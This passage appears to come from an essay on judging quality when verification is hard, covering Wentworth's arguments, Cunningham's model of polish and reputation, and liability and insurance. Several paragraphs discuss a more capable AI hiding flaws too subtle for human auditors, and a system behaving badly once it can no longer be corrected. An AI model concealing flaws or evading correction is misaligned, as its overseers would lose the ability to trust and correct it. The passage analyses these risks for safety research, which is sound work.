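The vaccine was easy to judge only because researchers had already developed controlled trials. DirectedEvolution contrasted this with the case of Louis XV of France, who had plenty of money to offer for a smallpox vaccine but no standard way to tell whether one worked. Even household products can be hard to judge. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth and another researcher predicted how much a second hose would improve an air conditioner, having agreed in advance on how to measure the improvement. Both guessed much too high, and Wentworth concluded that the test mostly hadn't measured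 what they intended.

Wentworth also rejected the general principle that checking is easier than generating, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Mathematicians believe, but haven't proved, that many problems in one class have solutions that are easier to check than to find. But they define that class to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside it, checking can be harder than generating. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops.

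Commenters replied that a buyer can send back any program she doesn't understand, or ask for evidence with it. The newsletter Computer Things points out that if the programmer says a program stops within 1,000 steps, the buyer can check by running it for 1,000 steps. Likewise, it is hard to confirm that software is secure, but a person can usually confirm a particular flaw that a second AI points out.

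Finding flaws doesn't show when the last one has gone. One example proves that a flaw exists, but showing that there are none means ruling them out for every input. Wentworth argued that people wouldn't notice flaws too subtle for them to recognise, so never having seen one is weak evidence that none exist. A commenter answered that people can look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He had seen some entries from a contest for deceptive code that were easy to recognise once somebody explained the trick. That is reassuring about today's flaws, but less so about flaws that a more capable AI might hide.

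*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers some reassurance by noting that other sciences also have trouble evaluating work, so many people will try to solve the problem. But mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and the solutions may come too late. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that alignment is special because AI companies can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue but have only fallible human judgment for alignment, and because they can recover from a failed product but perhaps not from a failure of alignment.

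The commenter's contrast is overstated for much of the work, because auditors can already measure how often a method finds planted flaws. It is stronger for whether a system more capable than its auditors will behave well once they can no longer correct it, since nobody can get a second try at that.

### Polish and reputation

Readers who can't check quality rely on signs of it, such as good writing or a well-known author. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) sketches a model of how AI affects these signs. In the model, readers see only the sum of a document's quality and its polish. That sum used to be a useful sign of quality because good work was usually better polished. When AI makes polish easy for everyone, the sum becomes less informative and readers rely more on reputation, but they rely on reputation less when AI makes quality easy to check.

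For example, suppose half of all reports are sound, and that before AI, 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones were well written. Known authors write 80% of the sound reports and 40% of the unsound ones. An automatic check passes 90% of sound reports and 10% of unsound ones. These signs are independent of each other. The table shows the chance that a well-written report is sound.

| Situation | Known author | Unknown author |
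|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 86% | 50% |
| Every report is well written | 67% | 25% |
| Every report is well written, and this one passes the check | 95% | 75% |

The check helps unknown authors most. When no check can test a quality, readers are left with the middle row, and sound work by unknown authors suffers. Cunningham expects reputation to matter less for properties people can judge from the document, and more for claims about the outside world, which are hard to verify. But if nobody ever finds out whether a work has a quality, even a famous author's name is weak evidence of it.

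### Liability and insurance in place of a test

A seller who has to pay for the harm he causes has a reason to take care even when the buyer can't watch him. But somebody still has to notice the harm, trace it to him and show that he broke a rule or a promise. This table shows how well that incentive works for each kind of hidden quality.

| Hidden quality | What a court or contract can enforce | What escapes |
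|---|---|---|
| Whether an ethical judgment is right | Compliance with a written code | Whether the code is right |
| Whether an operation was needed | What competent doctors normally do | Whether this patient would have recovered without it |
| Whether a dam will survive a rare flood | Payment after a collapse | Mistakes that no flood exposes while the firm exists |
| What an answer left out | Disclosure of listed facts | Facts that nobody thought to list |
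| Errors too expensive to look for | Payment for harm that an error causes | Harm that nobody traces to the error |
| Whether information is worth its price | A refund if it proves false | True information that the buyer already had |

The seller must also be able to pay for the damage. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing, a collapse would do $10 billion of damage, and the firm that built it is worth $100 million. A precaution that costs $1 million and halves the risk would save the public $5 million on average. Bankruptcy caps the firm's loss at $100 million, so the precaution would save the firm only $50,000 on average, and the firm has no financial reason to take it.

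Requiring the firm to insure the full $10 billion would help, because an insurer could offer a lower premium in return for the precaution. But the insurer would then have to judge the risk. Car insurers can do this from past claims, which are frequent and mostly independent. An AI model that advises thousands of clinics could give them all the same bad advice on the same day, and a new model has no claims history. Its insurer would probably limit the cover or charge extra for the uncertainty.
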